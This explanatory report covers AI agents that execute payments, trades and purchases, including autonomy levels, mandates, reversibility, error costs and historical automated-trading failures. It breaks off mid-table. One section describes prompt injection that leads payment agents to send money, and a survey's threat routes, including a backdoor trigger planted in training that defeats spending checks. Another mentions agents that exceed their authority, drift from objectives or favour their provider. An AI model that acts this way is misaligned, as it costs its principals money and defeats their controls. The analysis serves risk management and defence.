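# AI agents that execute trades, payments, orders and purchases: risks and controls

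## From recommending a transaction to executing it

AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal on someone's behalf by planning several steps and using tools such as web browsers, databases and payment services. Banks and payment companies have used artificial intelligence since the 1980s, mostly to judge credit and spot fraud. In nearly all of that work, a person placed the order or sent the money, either directly or through a fixed rule that a person had written. Firms have now begun to let agents do this too. Mills (2026) describes this shift from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Mills reports that more than half of industry respondents are piloting or deploying agents, though mostly in narrow roles and under human oversight.

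Execution, which engineers also call actuation, means carrying out a decision so that money, goods or contractual duties change hands. A bad recommendation from an agent has no effect until somebody acts on it. If the agent executes the transaction itself, another party can hold its principal, the person or firm it acts for, to the resulting payment, trade or order.

### What makes software an agent

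There is no generally accepted definition of "AI agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare OpenAI's description, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. They point out that researchers use the same word for programs that call a tool, programs that pursue a long objective unaided and programs that adapt over time. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent broadly as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions within an environment. For buying and paying, a narrower definition is more useful: software, usually with a language model at its core, that plans several steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out.

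Software has long executed transactions without meeting that definition. A standing order pays a landlord £900 on the first of every month. A stockroom system buys 400 bearings whenever the count falls below 150. Many trading algorithms work the same way, for instance by splitting one large sale into small orders over an afternoon. In each case, a person chose the response in advance, and the software repeats it whenever the condition recurs. An agent instead receives a goal, such as keeping a production line supplied with bearings as cheaply as possible, and works out which suppliers to look at, whether to buy now or wait, and whether an equivalent part would do.

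In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) trace this difference to how the underlying technology works. Language models generate output by sampling from probabilities, so identical instructions can produce different results, but payment systems follow preset rules and must treat the same instruction the same way every time.

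The line between a fixed rule and an agent is not always clear. Some trading firms use machine learning to adjust their strategies, which puts their algorithms somewhere between the two. Mills notes that older rules-based workflows with little autonomy are now marketed as "agentic". His test for an agent is whether the system decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person.

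Advisory software can rank forty suppliers and draft the order, but a person still has to send it. An executing agent both chooses the transaction and carries it out, whereas fixed-rule automation carries out transactions without choosing them. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, similarly distinguishes machine learning that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions from agents that plan and execute complex goals.

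The board's final guidance asks firms to recognise that AI agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a CNA news report of October 2026. The draft had advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", but the final version drops that comparison.

A firm that deploys an agent makes separate decisions about what Feng and colleagues call agency and autonomy. Agency is what the agent's tools let it do, and autonomy is how far its developer designed it to run without its user. A program that can only call a calculator cannot move money, even if it runs unsupervised all day. If it also had the company's bank credentials, it would have considerable agency even if it stopped to ask before each payment.

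### Where execution begins

Mills adapts a five-level autonomy scale from Feng and colleagues and names each level after what the human does. The examples below are from Mills. The last column shows whether a transaction can go through without a person consenting to it specifically.

| Human role | What the AI does | Example | Transaction without specific consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Supports the person on demand | Summarises product terms | No |
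| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings products with the user's input | No |
| Consultant | Leads, while the person gives guidance | Builds a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences | No, in this example |
| Approver | Acts, while the person signs off key steps | Prepares an application or transfer for approval | Only for steps that need no sign-off |
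| Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance | Executes approved actions and logs them for review | Yes |

The review describes the consultant role in two ways. In the executive summary, the AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the human decides. In a later chapter, the system carries out the tasks and seeks guidance when it needs it. Feng and colleagues place execution at an earlier level, collaborator, where the agent and the user both execute tasks. But their running example is a research assignment on the economic effects of generative AI, where executing a task means opening web pages and downloading datasets, which creates no obligations between parties.

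The line between recommending a transaction and executing it falls within the approver level. An agent that prepares a transfer and waits for human approval, meaning a person's consent to one specific transaction, has not yet executed anything. In the version that Feng and colleagues describe, however, the user can specify beforehand which actions need approval, and the agent carries out the rest without asking. If the user requires approval only for payments above £5,000, the agent can make a £4,999 payment on its own.

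At the observer level, the human no longer consents to specific actions. In Mills's scheme, the system works within boundaries the human set in advance, whereas the observer in the original scale has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous, and Feng and colleagues regard the level of autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can restrict even a very capable agent.

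When a person no longer consents to each transaction, something must replace that consent. The usual candidate is a mandate, a recorded statement of what an agent may do for its principal, which might set a price ceiling, a list of payees or an expiry date. Davidovic and Tourpe describe this as a change from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". In one of their examples, a buyer tells an agent to get the latest book on a topic when it becomes available, on any platform, at the best price. A standing order also gives consent in advance, but it fixes the payee, amount and date, whereas a mandate lets the agent choose within set limits.

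Mills points out that an agent may act hours, days or weeks after its principal set the limits, and perhaps across several firms. Open banking, which lets customers allow other companies to use their account data and start payments, still requires a human to consent by clicking "approve". A bank that receives an agent's instruction therefore has to check whether the agent's delegation is valid, still in force and broad enough to cover the action. Newer payment protocols record the delegation as a cryptographically signed mandate, which software can check before money moves.

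### One reorder of machine parts

A factory might use an agent to restock bearings for its machines. If the factory needs 400 bearings at £18 each, but the agent mistakenly adds a zero and settles on 4,000, the purchase would cost £72,000 instead of £7,200. How hard the mistake is to undo depends on how far the order has progressed.

In the forecasting stage, the agent reads usage and maintenance records and predicts how many bearings the factory will need. The forecast doesn't commit anyone to a purchase, and anyone who notices an error can correct it at no cost. A purely advisory system stops here or drafts an order for a human buyer to send.

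The agent sends the supplier a purchase order, a formal offer to buy stated goods at a stated price. If the order is a mistake, in common-law countries such as England and the United States the buyer can generally withdraw it with one message to the supplier before the supplier accepts, unless a binding promise keeps the offer open.

The contract forms when the supplier accepts the order, either by confirming it or, in many cases, by simply shipping the goods. The supplier then owes 4,000 bearings and the factory owes £72,000 for them. To cancel, the factory needs the supplier's agreement or a cancellation clause; otherwise it is in breach and must compensate the supplier for its loss. That loss may be modest for a standard bearing that the supplier can resell, but it can approach the full price for parts machined to the factory's own drawings. A mistake rarely releases the buyer from the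 contract unless the supplier knew or ought to have known of it.

Execution has already happened at this stage, although no money has moved. In procurement, the duty to pay can arise weeks before the payment. Mills calls payment the final step in any retail finance journey and says that nothing happens for the consumer until money moves. That fairly describes switching a savings account, but not procurement.

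On delivery, the factory can inspect the bearings and reject them if they are damaged or the wrong size. It can't reject them on the ground that it ordered too many, because the contract calls for 4,000 sound bearings. After the factory accepts the goods, its right to return them narrows further and may depend on the supplier's returns policy and a restocking fee.

**Invoice.** An invoice is a request for payment already due under the contract, and the factory can dispute it before paying. Most large buyers run a three-way match at this point, checking that the purchase order, delivery record and invoice agree before they pay. The match would catch a supplier that shipped 3,000 bearings and billed for 4,000. It would miss the agent's mistake because all three documents show the same wrong number.

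Segregation of duties, the older safeguard against a bad order, bars any one person or system from requesting, approving and paying for the same purchase. Agents make this rule harder to keep because much of their purpose is to combine steps. Davidovic and Tourpe describe warehouse systems that detect an incoming delivery, retrieve the billing information and initiate the payment. If a factory also lets such a system raise and approve orders, one piece of software can request, approve and pay for the same purchase.

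**Payment.** The factory can usually stop a scheduled payment until its bank processes it. The payment then reaches settlement finality, the point after which a payment or trade cannot be undone without the recipient's consent or a legal claim. If a clerical error causes a supplier to be paid £72,000 for a £7,200 invoice, the supplier generally has to return the difference. But here the factory owed the full £72,000, so it has no such claim and can only ask the supplier to return the money.

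A share order goes through similar stages much faster. An agent that offers to buy 1,000 shares at or below a set price can cancel while the order waits at the exchange. A market order, which is filled at whatever price is on offer, is matched with a seller within a fraction of a second if the share is heavily traded. The match immediately binds both sides. Settlement, the swap of shares for cash, follows one business day later in the United States, but the buyer cannot use that day to back out. In practice, a buyer that no longer wants the shares has to sell them at the market price.

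### How far each transaction can be reversed

Davidovic and Tourpe put card clearing, instant payment networks, central banks' large-value systems and distributed ledgers into a single settlement layer, which executes instructions "with irrevocable legal finality". This describes adequately how the underlying systems settle, but it is less helpful to a buyer who wants the money back, because card networks and banks add refund and dispute rules on top of settlement, and those rules differ a great deal. The table gives the usual position, which varies by country and contract. It includes stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep their value equal to that of a currency such as the dollar.

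| Transaction | When the sender can still cancel | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Until the merchant completes the charge, normally through the merchant | A refund from the merchant, or a chargeback, in which the card issuer reclaims the money for fraud, non-delivery or faulty goods, often for some months |
| Ordinary bank transfer | Until the bank processes it, which can take hours or days for batch payments | A recall request that the recipient can often refuse; some batch systems allow reversal of duplicates and wrong amounts within days |
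| Instant payment | In practice, not at all once sent | A request to the recipient; some countries, including the UK, make banks reimburse many scam victims |
| Stablecoin transfer | Until the network confirms it, typically within seconds or minutes | A voluntary return by the recipient; some issuers can freeze tokens, which does not by itself return them |
| Executed trade | Until the exchange matches the order | An opposite trade at the current price; exchanges cancel some trades at clearly erroneous prices, under narrow rules |
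| Accepted purchase order | Until the supplier accepts | The supplier's consent, a cancellation clause or payment of damages; rejection of goods that do not match the order |

Cards offer the best protection. Most of the remedies in the right-hand column, however, cover fraud, a processing error or a failure by the other side. A cardholder can charge back bearings that never arrived, but generally not bearings that arrived on time and that her agent should not have bought. An agent that chooses badly within its mandate therefore leaves its principal with the weakest claim to a reversal. If the agent exceeded its mandate, the principal can at least argue that nobody authorised the payment, although Davidovic and Tourpe consider the law on consent and liability unsettled for payments that no person specifically instructed.

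Mills expects financial firms to automate most freely where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls on high-value actions. This is awkward to apply to purchasing, because an order that is easy to reverse can suddenly become hard to reverse, and when that happens depends partly on the other party's systems. If a factory places an order with an extra zero, it has an evening to notice the mistake if the supplier's clerk confirms orders the next morning, but no time if the supplier's software confirms them on receipt.

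## Why execution changes the stakes

The factory in the bearings example could have cancelled its mistaken order at no cost if anyone had read it before the supplier accepted. Other arguments against letting agents execute concern speed, finality, vague instructions, fraud and the behaviour of many agents at once. These are often presented as one worry, but some are much stronger than others when agents are compared with the people who do the same work today.

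### The reader who drops out

A firm used to need a person to turn a recommendation into an instruction, and that person had to read it. A clerk entering a £72,000 payment for bearings may remember that last month's bill was £7,200. The firm pays her to type and may never have thought of her as a control, so when it automates the typing, it removes that check without deciding to.

How much protection a firm loses by removing a human reviewer depends on how closely she was reading. Someone on her three-hundredth invoice of the day may notice very little, and Mills warns that human oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much to check or trust the software too readily. A firm can also partly replace her with a fixed rule, such as one that holds any order more than three times the usual size. The argument is strongest when a firm removes an attentive reviewer and puts nothing in her place.

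### The cost of a run of errors

An agent that gets something wrong may go on getting it wrong until somebody notices. The expected loss from such a run of errors is the product of six terms:

> expected loss = payments a day × error rate × share missed by review × mean value × days until detection × share not recovered

Suppose a hypothetical company lets an agent make 2,000 supplier payments a day, averaging $4,000 each. If 0.5% of them are wrong, that is ten payments, or $40,000, a day. If nobody reviews the payments and the company finds the problem after five days, the wrong payments total $200,000. The company recovers 70% of that and loses $60,000. If a reviewer stops 80% of the wrong payments before they are sent, the loss falls to $12,000.

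Since the terms multiply, a company can offset a weakness in one by improving another. An agent with twice the error rate costs no more if the company notices its errors in half the time.

Speed matters less when the number of payments is fixed. A company with 2,000 invoices to pay in a day won't make more wrong payments just because an agent pays them faster than clerks would. But the agent can send the whole batch in the first minute, before any supplier has had time to call about a missing payment. Speed does far more damage when software can keep generating new transactions. In 2012, faulty software lost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

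Finality affects the last term. If the company sent the same payments over a network from which it recovered nothing, its loss would rise from $60,000 to $200,000. A clerk's instant payment is as final as an agent's, so finality alone is no reason to prefer the clerk. But an agent may also choose how to pay, and Davidovic and Tourpe expect agents to favour payment methods that complete quickly, which are often the hardest to reverse. They see the main danger as letting adaptive software make irreversible payments without proper controls, rather than its use of probabilities itself.

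### One fault, a hundred wrong payments

So far the example has assumed that payment errors occur independently. Suppose instead that a bad update to the supplier file puts in the wrong account number for one payment in ten, and the company finds out after half a day. By then 100 of 1,000 payments, worth $400,000, have gone to the wrong accounts. At the same recovery rate, the company permanently loses $120,000, which is twice the earlier unreviewed loss in a tenth of the time.

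A reviewer who compares each payment with the supplier file can stop scattered mistakes, but she may miss bad payments when the file itself is wrong, because they will all match it.

An average error rate gives almost no warning of this. If errors were independent, at a rate of 0.5%, a half-day batch of 1,000 payments would contain about five, give or take two or so. A hundred errors would be more than forty standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen. It happens here because the agent repeated a single error in the file a hundred times. The company's exposure depends on how often the file goes wrong, which an error rate per payment doesn't measure. The fault would also barely show up in the annual accuracy figure. The company makes 500,000 payments over 250 working days, so an otherwise perfect agent would finish the year with an accuracy of 99.98%.

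*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines risk similarly, as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. It adds that severity is commonly heavy-tailed for agents, meaning that most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic. Average severity then depends heavily on rare events that a test of several thousand payments may not include. A related problem is that the $4,000 in the formula is the average of all payments, while the loss depends on the average of the wrong ones. If the agent mostly makes mistakes on large, unusual invoices that average $40,000, the five-day loss without review is $600,000.

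*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the severity of failures as a dimension of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the ability to recognise likely failure. It cites civil aviation, where the US regulator works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A finance department could set a comparable target, such as an acceptable chance of losing more than $1 million in a day, but the department could not use an accuracy score to check whether the agent met that target.

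### Room for misreading

A standing order leaves nothing to interpret, but a factory that tells an agent never to let its production line run out of bearings leaves the agent to decide how many are enough. Buying ten years' supply would satisfy that instruction.

Economists have long studied this as the principal-agent problem. People delegate because acting for themselves is costly or requires knowledge they lack, and for much the same reasons they can't fully monitor whoever acts for them. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software lengthens the chain of delegation. An agent may rely on one company's model, another's data and a third's digital wallet, and every step that matters financially has to stay within the principal's mandate. Davidovic and Tourpe add that agents may drift from their original objectives or favour their provider's interests, and that consumers are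 not always clear about their own financial goals.

A mandate can also loosen without anyone rewriting it. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB notes in its final guidance that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

Human buyers also misread instructions, but one told to keep the line supplied would probably question an order for ten years' stock. Tighter wording removes the risk only by removing the agent's discretion, because a mandate that fixes the part, supplier, quantity and date is a standing order. Misreading is expensive mainly because, as with the extra zero, the factory owes the full price and recovers only what it can get by reselling the bearings.

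### Misleading the agent to reach the money

Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in something it reads, such as an invoice or a web page, as an instruction. An attacker who uses it against an advisory system still has to get the recommendation past a person. If the system executes transactions without human approval, the injection alone may be enough.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on agents that hold money, sort the threats into five groups:

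- **Agent integrity:** an attacker corrupts what the agent reads, remembers or learned in training, or the tools it uses.
- **Transaction authorisation:** the agent spends beyond its authority, misuses its credentials or sends a payment that differs from what it decided.
- **Trust between agents:** other agents use false identities, manipulate a negotiation or collude.
- **Market manipulation:** someone uses agents to move prices, or plants signals that set off many agents at once.
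- **Regulatory compliance:** agents obscure who owns the money, or leave too poor a record for anyone to assign responsibility.

The survey also traces twelve routes by which a weakness in one part of a system causes harm in another. Mao and colleagues consider four of them the most immediate: malicious text that triggers a payment, a tool that supplies false data, a tool that alters a payment after the agent has decided on it, and a tampered software component. The evidence is still limited, as they list at most three directly supporting works for any route and only one each for five of the twelve. They call some routes speculative, including one in which a hidden trigger planted during a model's training defeats a spending check. The survey focuses mainly on blockchain payments and online services, so its findings may not apply to ordinary bank transfers.

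Criminals already trick people into sending money, for instance by emailing a clerk "new bank details" for a real supplier. With an AI agent, though, an attacker may be able to rehearse on a copy of the same model, and text that works once may work on every company that uses that model. A clerical error can affect any payment, but a thief chooses large ones sent by irreversible methods, so both the amount lost and the share never recovered rise. The reply that people also make mistakes is much weaker against this argument than against the argument from finality.

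### Many agents acting alike

Correlated behaviour means many agents acting alike at the same time because they share models, data or goals. Mao and colleagues point out that limits on each agent can't prevent it, because every agent may stay within its authority while their combined actions cause harm. For example, ten thousand agents, each allowed to sell $50,000 of shares, can together sell $500 million in a minute.

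Adding forecasters helps less when their errors are correlated. Under a standard formula, averaging the forecasts of *n* equally accurate forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is equivalent to averaging those of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The formula then implies a correlation of roughly 0.68, at which even a thousand forecasters would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. A firm that asks nine similar models to check an agent's decision may therefore learn little more than it would from the agent alone.

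Agents that act alike can correct a price quickly if their shared view is right, but they can do harm when it is wrong or when they all need the same scarce thing at once, such as a buyer in a falling market. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language-model agents replaced conventional trading algorithms. The most advanced models showed correlated behaviour that failed to correct mispricing, and the correlation grew with capability. Yet for every model family studied, prices moved closer to the asset's true value as the share of language-model agents rose. Human investors herd too, and conventional algorithms were already part of the US flash crash of May 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. It is not yet known whether a few widely used models would make such episodes more frequent.

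### Who bears the cost

Davidovic and Tourpe's April 2026 note for the IMF classifies eleven risks of AI agents in payments by who creates them and who bears the cost. In the table, "payment firms" means banks, card companies and other payment service providers.

| Risk | Whose actions create it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction gap | Account holders who give broad mandates; agents that pay without an instruction for each payment | Account holders, payment firms, payment systems |
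| Opaque decisions | Developers, deployers and platforms | Users, payment firms, supervisors |
| Payment at machine speed | Agents and platforms; payment firms that fail to slow them | Payment firms, payment systems, end users |
| Authorisation that nobody can trace | Payment firms and platforms with poor audit records | Payment firms, users, courts and regulators |
| Unclear liability | Account holders, payment firms, system operators | Payment firms, users, payment systems |
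| Product liability | Model providers, integrators, platforms | Payment firms, platforms or users; possibly model providers |
| Correlated payment timing or routing | Agents with similar models and goals | Payment systems, payment firms, end users |
| Liquidity stress during the day | Agents that optimise timing; payment firms that set no constraints | Payment systems, central banks, other participants |
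| Cyberattack | Platforms with many connected tools and weak access controls | Users, payment firms, payment systems |
| Ledger settlement without legal finality | System designers | Users, intermediaries, the legal system |
| Gaps in supervision | Regulators that lag behind; platforms that operate across borders | The financial system at large, regulators |

Most payment rules require a payment to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent, but a mandate gives an AI agent only general authority. The account holder may face payments she did not expect, and her bank has to handle the dispute. If nobody kept records that would show whether the mandate covered a particular payment, the bank may be liable because it can't prove that its customer authorised it.

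Agents that all pay at the same time strain the systems banks use to pay each other, because banks fund outgoing payments with incoming ones. A bank that must send and receive $100 million in a day needs only about $10 million in its account if it alternates between sending and receiving $10 million. If its customers' agents all choose nine in the morning as the best time to pay, and the incoming money arrives at four, the bank needs the full $100 million at nine. A bank without it must borrow, perhaps from the central bank, or delay its payments, which leaves other banks short. The companies whose agents chose the timing may bear little of that cost, so they have little reason to change it.

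Davidovic and Tourpe give no probabilities or amounts for these risks. They judge that all eleven involve a market failure that could justify public intervention, which is little help to a regulator deciding where to start. They propose keeping agents' decisions separate from authorisation and settlement.

### The case for letting agents execute

People regularly make mistakes with money, such as transposing digits, paying invoices twice or falling for forged emails. If the invented company's clerks got 1% of payments wrong, their errors would cost it $120,000 over five days, compared with $60,000 for the agent's over the same period. A company that expects the agent to be perfect and never measures its clerks' errors may keep the clerks even if they lose it more money.

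Agents can also check every transaction, while human auditors usually check a sample. Davidovic and Tourpe describe compliance agents that evaluate transactions continuously instead of in periodic batches, and AI systems at Visa and Mastercard that score a payment for fraud risk within milliseconds. Such checks can find errors sooner. Finding the errors after one day instead of five would cut the company's loss from $60,000 to $12,000, the same reduction the human reviewer achieved. But the checking agent may not be independent. If it uses the same model or reads the same corrupted supplier file as the agent it checks, it may miss the same errors.

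Capping an agent's spending limits the possible loss without requiring an estimate of how good the agent is. An agent that can spend at most $200 a month on office supplies cannot lose more than that, even if it makes mistakes or someone misleads it. The cap has to apply to total spending, because a limit of $200 per purchase would not stop a hundred purchases. Mao and colleagues warn that the most damaging attacks are often cumulative, with each step plausible on its own.

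Putting a person between recommendation and execution can also delay good recommendations. Mills puts the amount of money in low-interest UK accounts at £300 billion. Advice to move savings has no effect until the saver acts, whereas an agent with the right mandate could move them. PYMNTS reports that the FSB, in its guidance, also asks firms to recognise the risks of not adopting AI, including a weaker capacity to detect cyber threats. Gong argues that agents reduce the cost of finding services, agreeing terms and paying, but add the cost of verifying what they did. He concludes that the aim should be the widest range of actions that a principal can safely delegate, which he calls bounded autonomy.

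Where that range ends depends on quantities that someone has to measure. Suppose clerks get 0.5% of payments wrong and an agent only 0.2%. If nobody reviews the payments and 30% of the misdirected money is never recovered, the clerks' errors cost the invented company $60,000 a week and the agent's $24,000. One half-day fault in the supplier file, at $120,000, would use up a little over three weeks of that saving. If clerks would have spotted the fault, the agent is still far cheaper when the fault occurs once a year, but more expensive when it occurs every fortnight. A fault that ran for five days would cost $1.2 million, or almost eight months of savings. The company would therefore need to measure how often such faults occur, how long they last, and how many errors a reviewer would catch in the work of an agent that is nearly always right.

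## What earlier automated trading and buying failures showed

Regulators and companies have documented how long errors in older software ran, which checks missed them and what they cost in three trading failures and one home-buying business. The software followed fixed rules or price forecasts, so it was not an agent in the sense used here. The four cases are well known because they went badly, so they don't show how often automated trading fails.

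### May 2010: a sale with no price limit

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American fund manager set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed. The firm used an automated program whose main instruction was to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

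Selling a fixed share of volume means trying to sell faster when traders panic, because panic raises volume. The program would aim to sell 1,800 contracts if 20,000 changed hands in one minute, and 9,000 if 100,000 did, however far the price had fallen. Volume can also be high because short-term traders are passing the same contracts among themselves, even when few buyers want to keep them.

The program started at 2:32 p.m. and sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 an automatic exchange safeguard called stop logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, while the program kept selling until 2:51.

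The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US shares, investigated the flash crash of May 6, 2010. Their staff report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, describes how share indices that were already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that some individual shares traded for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000. No single figure exists for the losses, which fell on those who sold near the bottom.

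The program did exactly what its user asked. The missing check was a price floor, below which it would have stopped selling.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, responded that the sale was a genuine hedge and that its markets and safeguards had worked properly. An exchange has an interest in that conclusion, but some of the numbers support it. FOW reports that investors reducing their holdings sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts in those 13 minutes, and the program accounted for less than half of that. The whole sale was 1.3% of the day's volume, which CME Group puts at 5.7 million contracts, but a daily total is a poor comparison for a sale that took 19 minutes. The program seems to have triggered the crash in a nervous market rather than been its only cause.

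### August 2012: old code at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's old "on" switch for something else, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked his work, because Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

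When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers ran correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending orders for customers whose orders it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

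Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff watched a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. Their monitoring screen lagged behind the market and didn't display the limits. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

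A second technician checking the installation could have prevented this, as could a control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Knight also had a warning the year before, when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### May 2022: Citigroup's $444 billion basket

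On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the dollar value and another for the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,684 a unit, this created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion, as the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) sets out.

The trader did check the total, but the field that showed it multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

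A pop-up box then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which traders could not override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once without scrolling down. The list included a warning about the basket's total value, but it gave no figure because of the missing market data. A last confirmation box correctly showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

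The FCA followed the orders through Citigroup's systems:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders at entry | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system refused orders, for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading system suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders could still trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

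Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, less than 1% of the amount that reached its trading algorithm. Controls were only part of the reason it didn't sell more. The trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread sales over the whole day, so most of the basket was still unsold when the trader cancelled it.

The teams monitoring for such errors missed this one. One team, covering for absent colleagues, did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its warning email 20 minutes after the order was cancelled. The trader noticed at 09:07, when a risk screen that should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion showed a negative one of $800 million and growing. The order was cancelled at 09:10:30, after several attempts.

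By then a broad index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it £61.6 million in total. The most important missing control was a hard block on any basket whose total value exceeded a set limit. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, and its limit was $4 billion at the time of the incident. The London desk added the same limit 11 days after the error.

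### 2021: Zillow's houses

Zillow, an American property website, also bought homes directly from their owners and resold them, relying on its own forecasts of house prices. Between July and September 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). In November it announced it would close the home-buying business and cut a quarter of its workforce.

Zillow Group wrote down its homes by about $304 million for that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back. It also expected to lose another $240–265 million in the next quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. Fortune (2021) reports that Zillow then held 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy 8,200 more, so the next quarter's expected loss comes to roughly $30,000 for each home under contract. Like the factory with its accepted purchase order, Zillow knew it was overpaying but had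 already signed the contracts.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, saying that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. No faulty server or mistyped number was involved. Each purchase could look reasonable on its own because the price matched the forecast. But a forecast that is too high across a whole market affects thousands of purchases at once, much as a bad supplier file affects every payment that relies on it. Zillow also couldn't tell whether it had paid the right price for a home until it resold it, and it was buying three homes for each one it sold.

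Forecasting was only one of Zillow's reasons for closing the business. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as also saying that the business would need too much capital to become consistently profitable. No regulator has reconstructed what happened, as regulators did for the trading failures, and it is less clear how much of each offer came from software and how much from staff. The case is therefore better evidence about buying quickly on a shared forecast than about removing people from the decision.

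### The controls that markets now require

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can reject an order before it reaches the market. In November 2010, six months after the crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, which makes such checks compulsory for brokers with direct access to US exchanges. As the SEC explains in its order against Knight, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block:

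- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders with a price or size outside set ranges, whether one at a time or over a short period;
- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The European Union's main equivalent is Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6), a 2017 regulation for firms that trade by algorithm, which the UK kept after leaving the EU. It covers how firms build and release their software in more detail than the American rule does. Firms must test an algorithm against each exchange's systems, test how it behaves in stressed markets and introduce it in a controlled way. Their compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithm works. Firms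 must also limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages sent. They need a kill switch, which stops a system from sending further transactions and, where possible, cancels pending ones.

Exchanges have their own safeguards, which work even if a firm's controls fail. The stop logic used in May 2010 is meant to keep a sudden price move from setting off a chain of automatic sell orders (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Since the crash, US exchanges have also introduced moving price bands for individual shares. If a share stays stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, its trading pauses for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts the whole US share market for 15 minutes, except late in the day. The indices fell by more than that on 6 May 2010, but the threshold was higher then.

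The table shows what each control did, or probably would have done, in the four cases.

| Control | May 2010 | Knight | Citigroup | Zillow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limit | Would have stopped the program once prices fell far enough | Knight had one, but it did not cover these orders | Suspended 8 orders at a 15% price move; a 5% setting would have suspended more | Little use, because the forecast itself was wrong |
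| Size limit on each order | No, the seller wanted the full amount | No, the average trade was about 100 shares | Blocked 58 orders | No, each purchase was one home |
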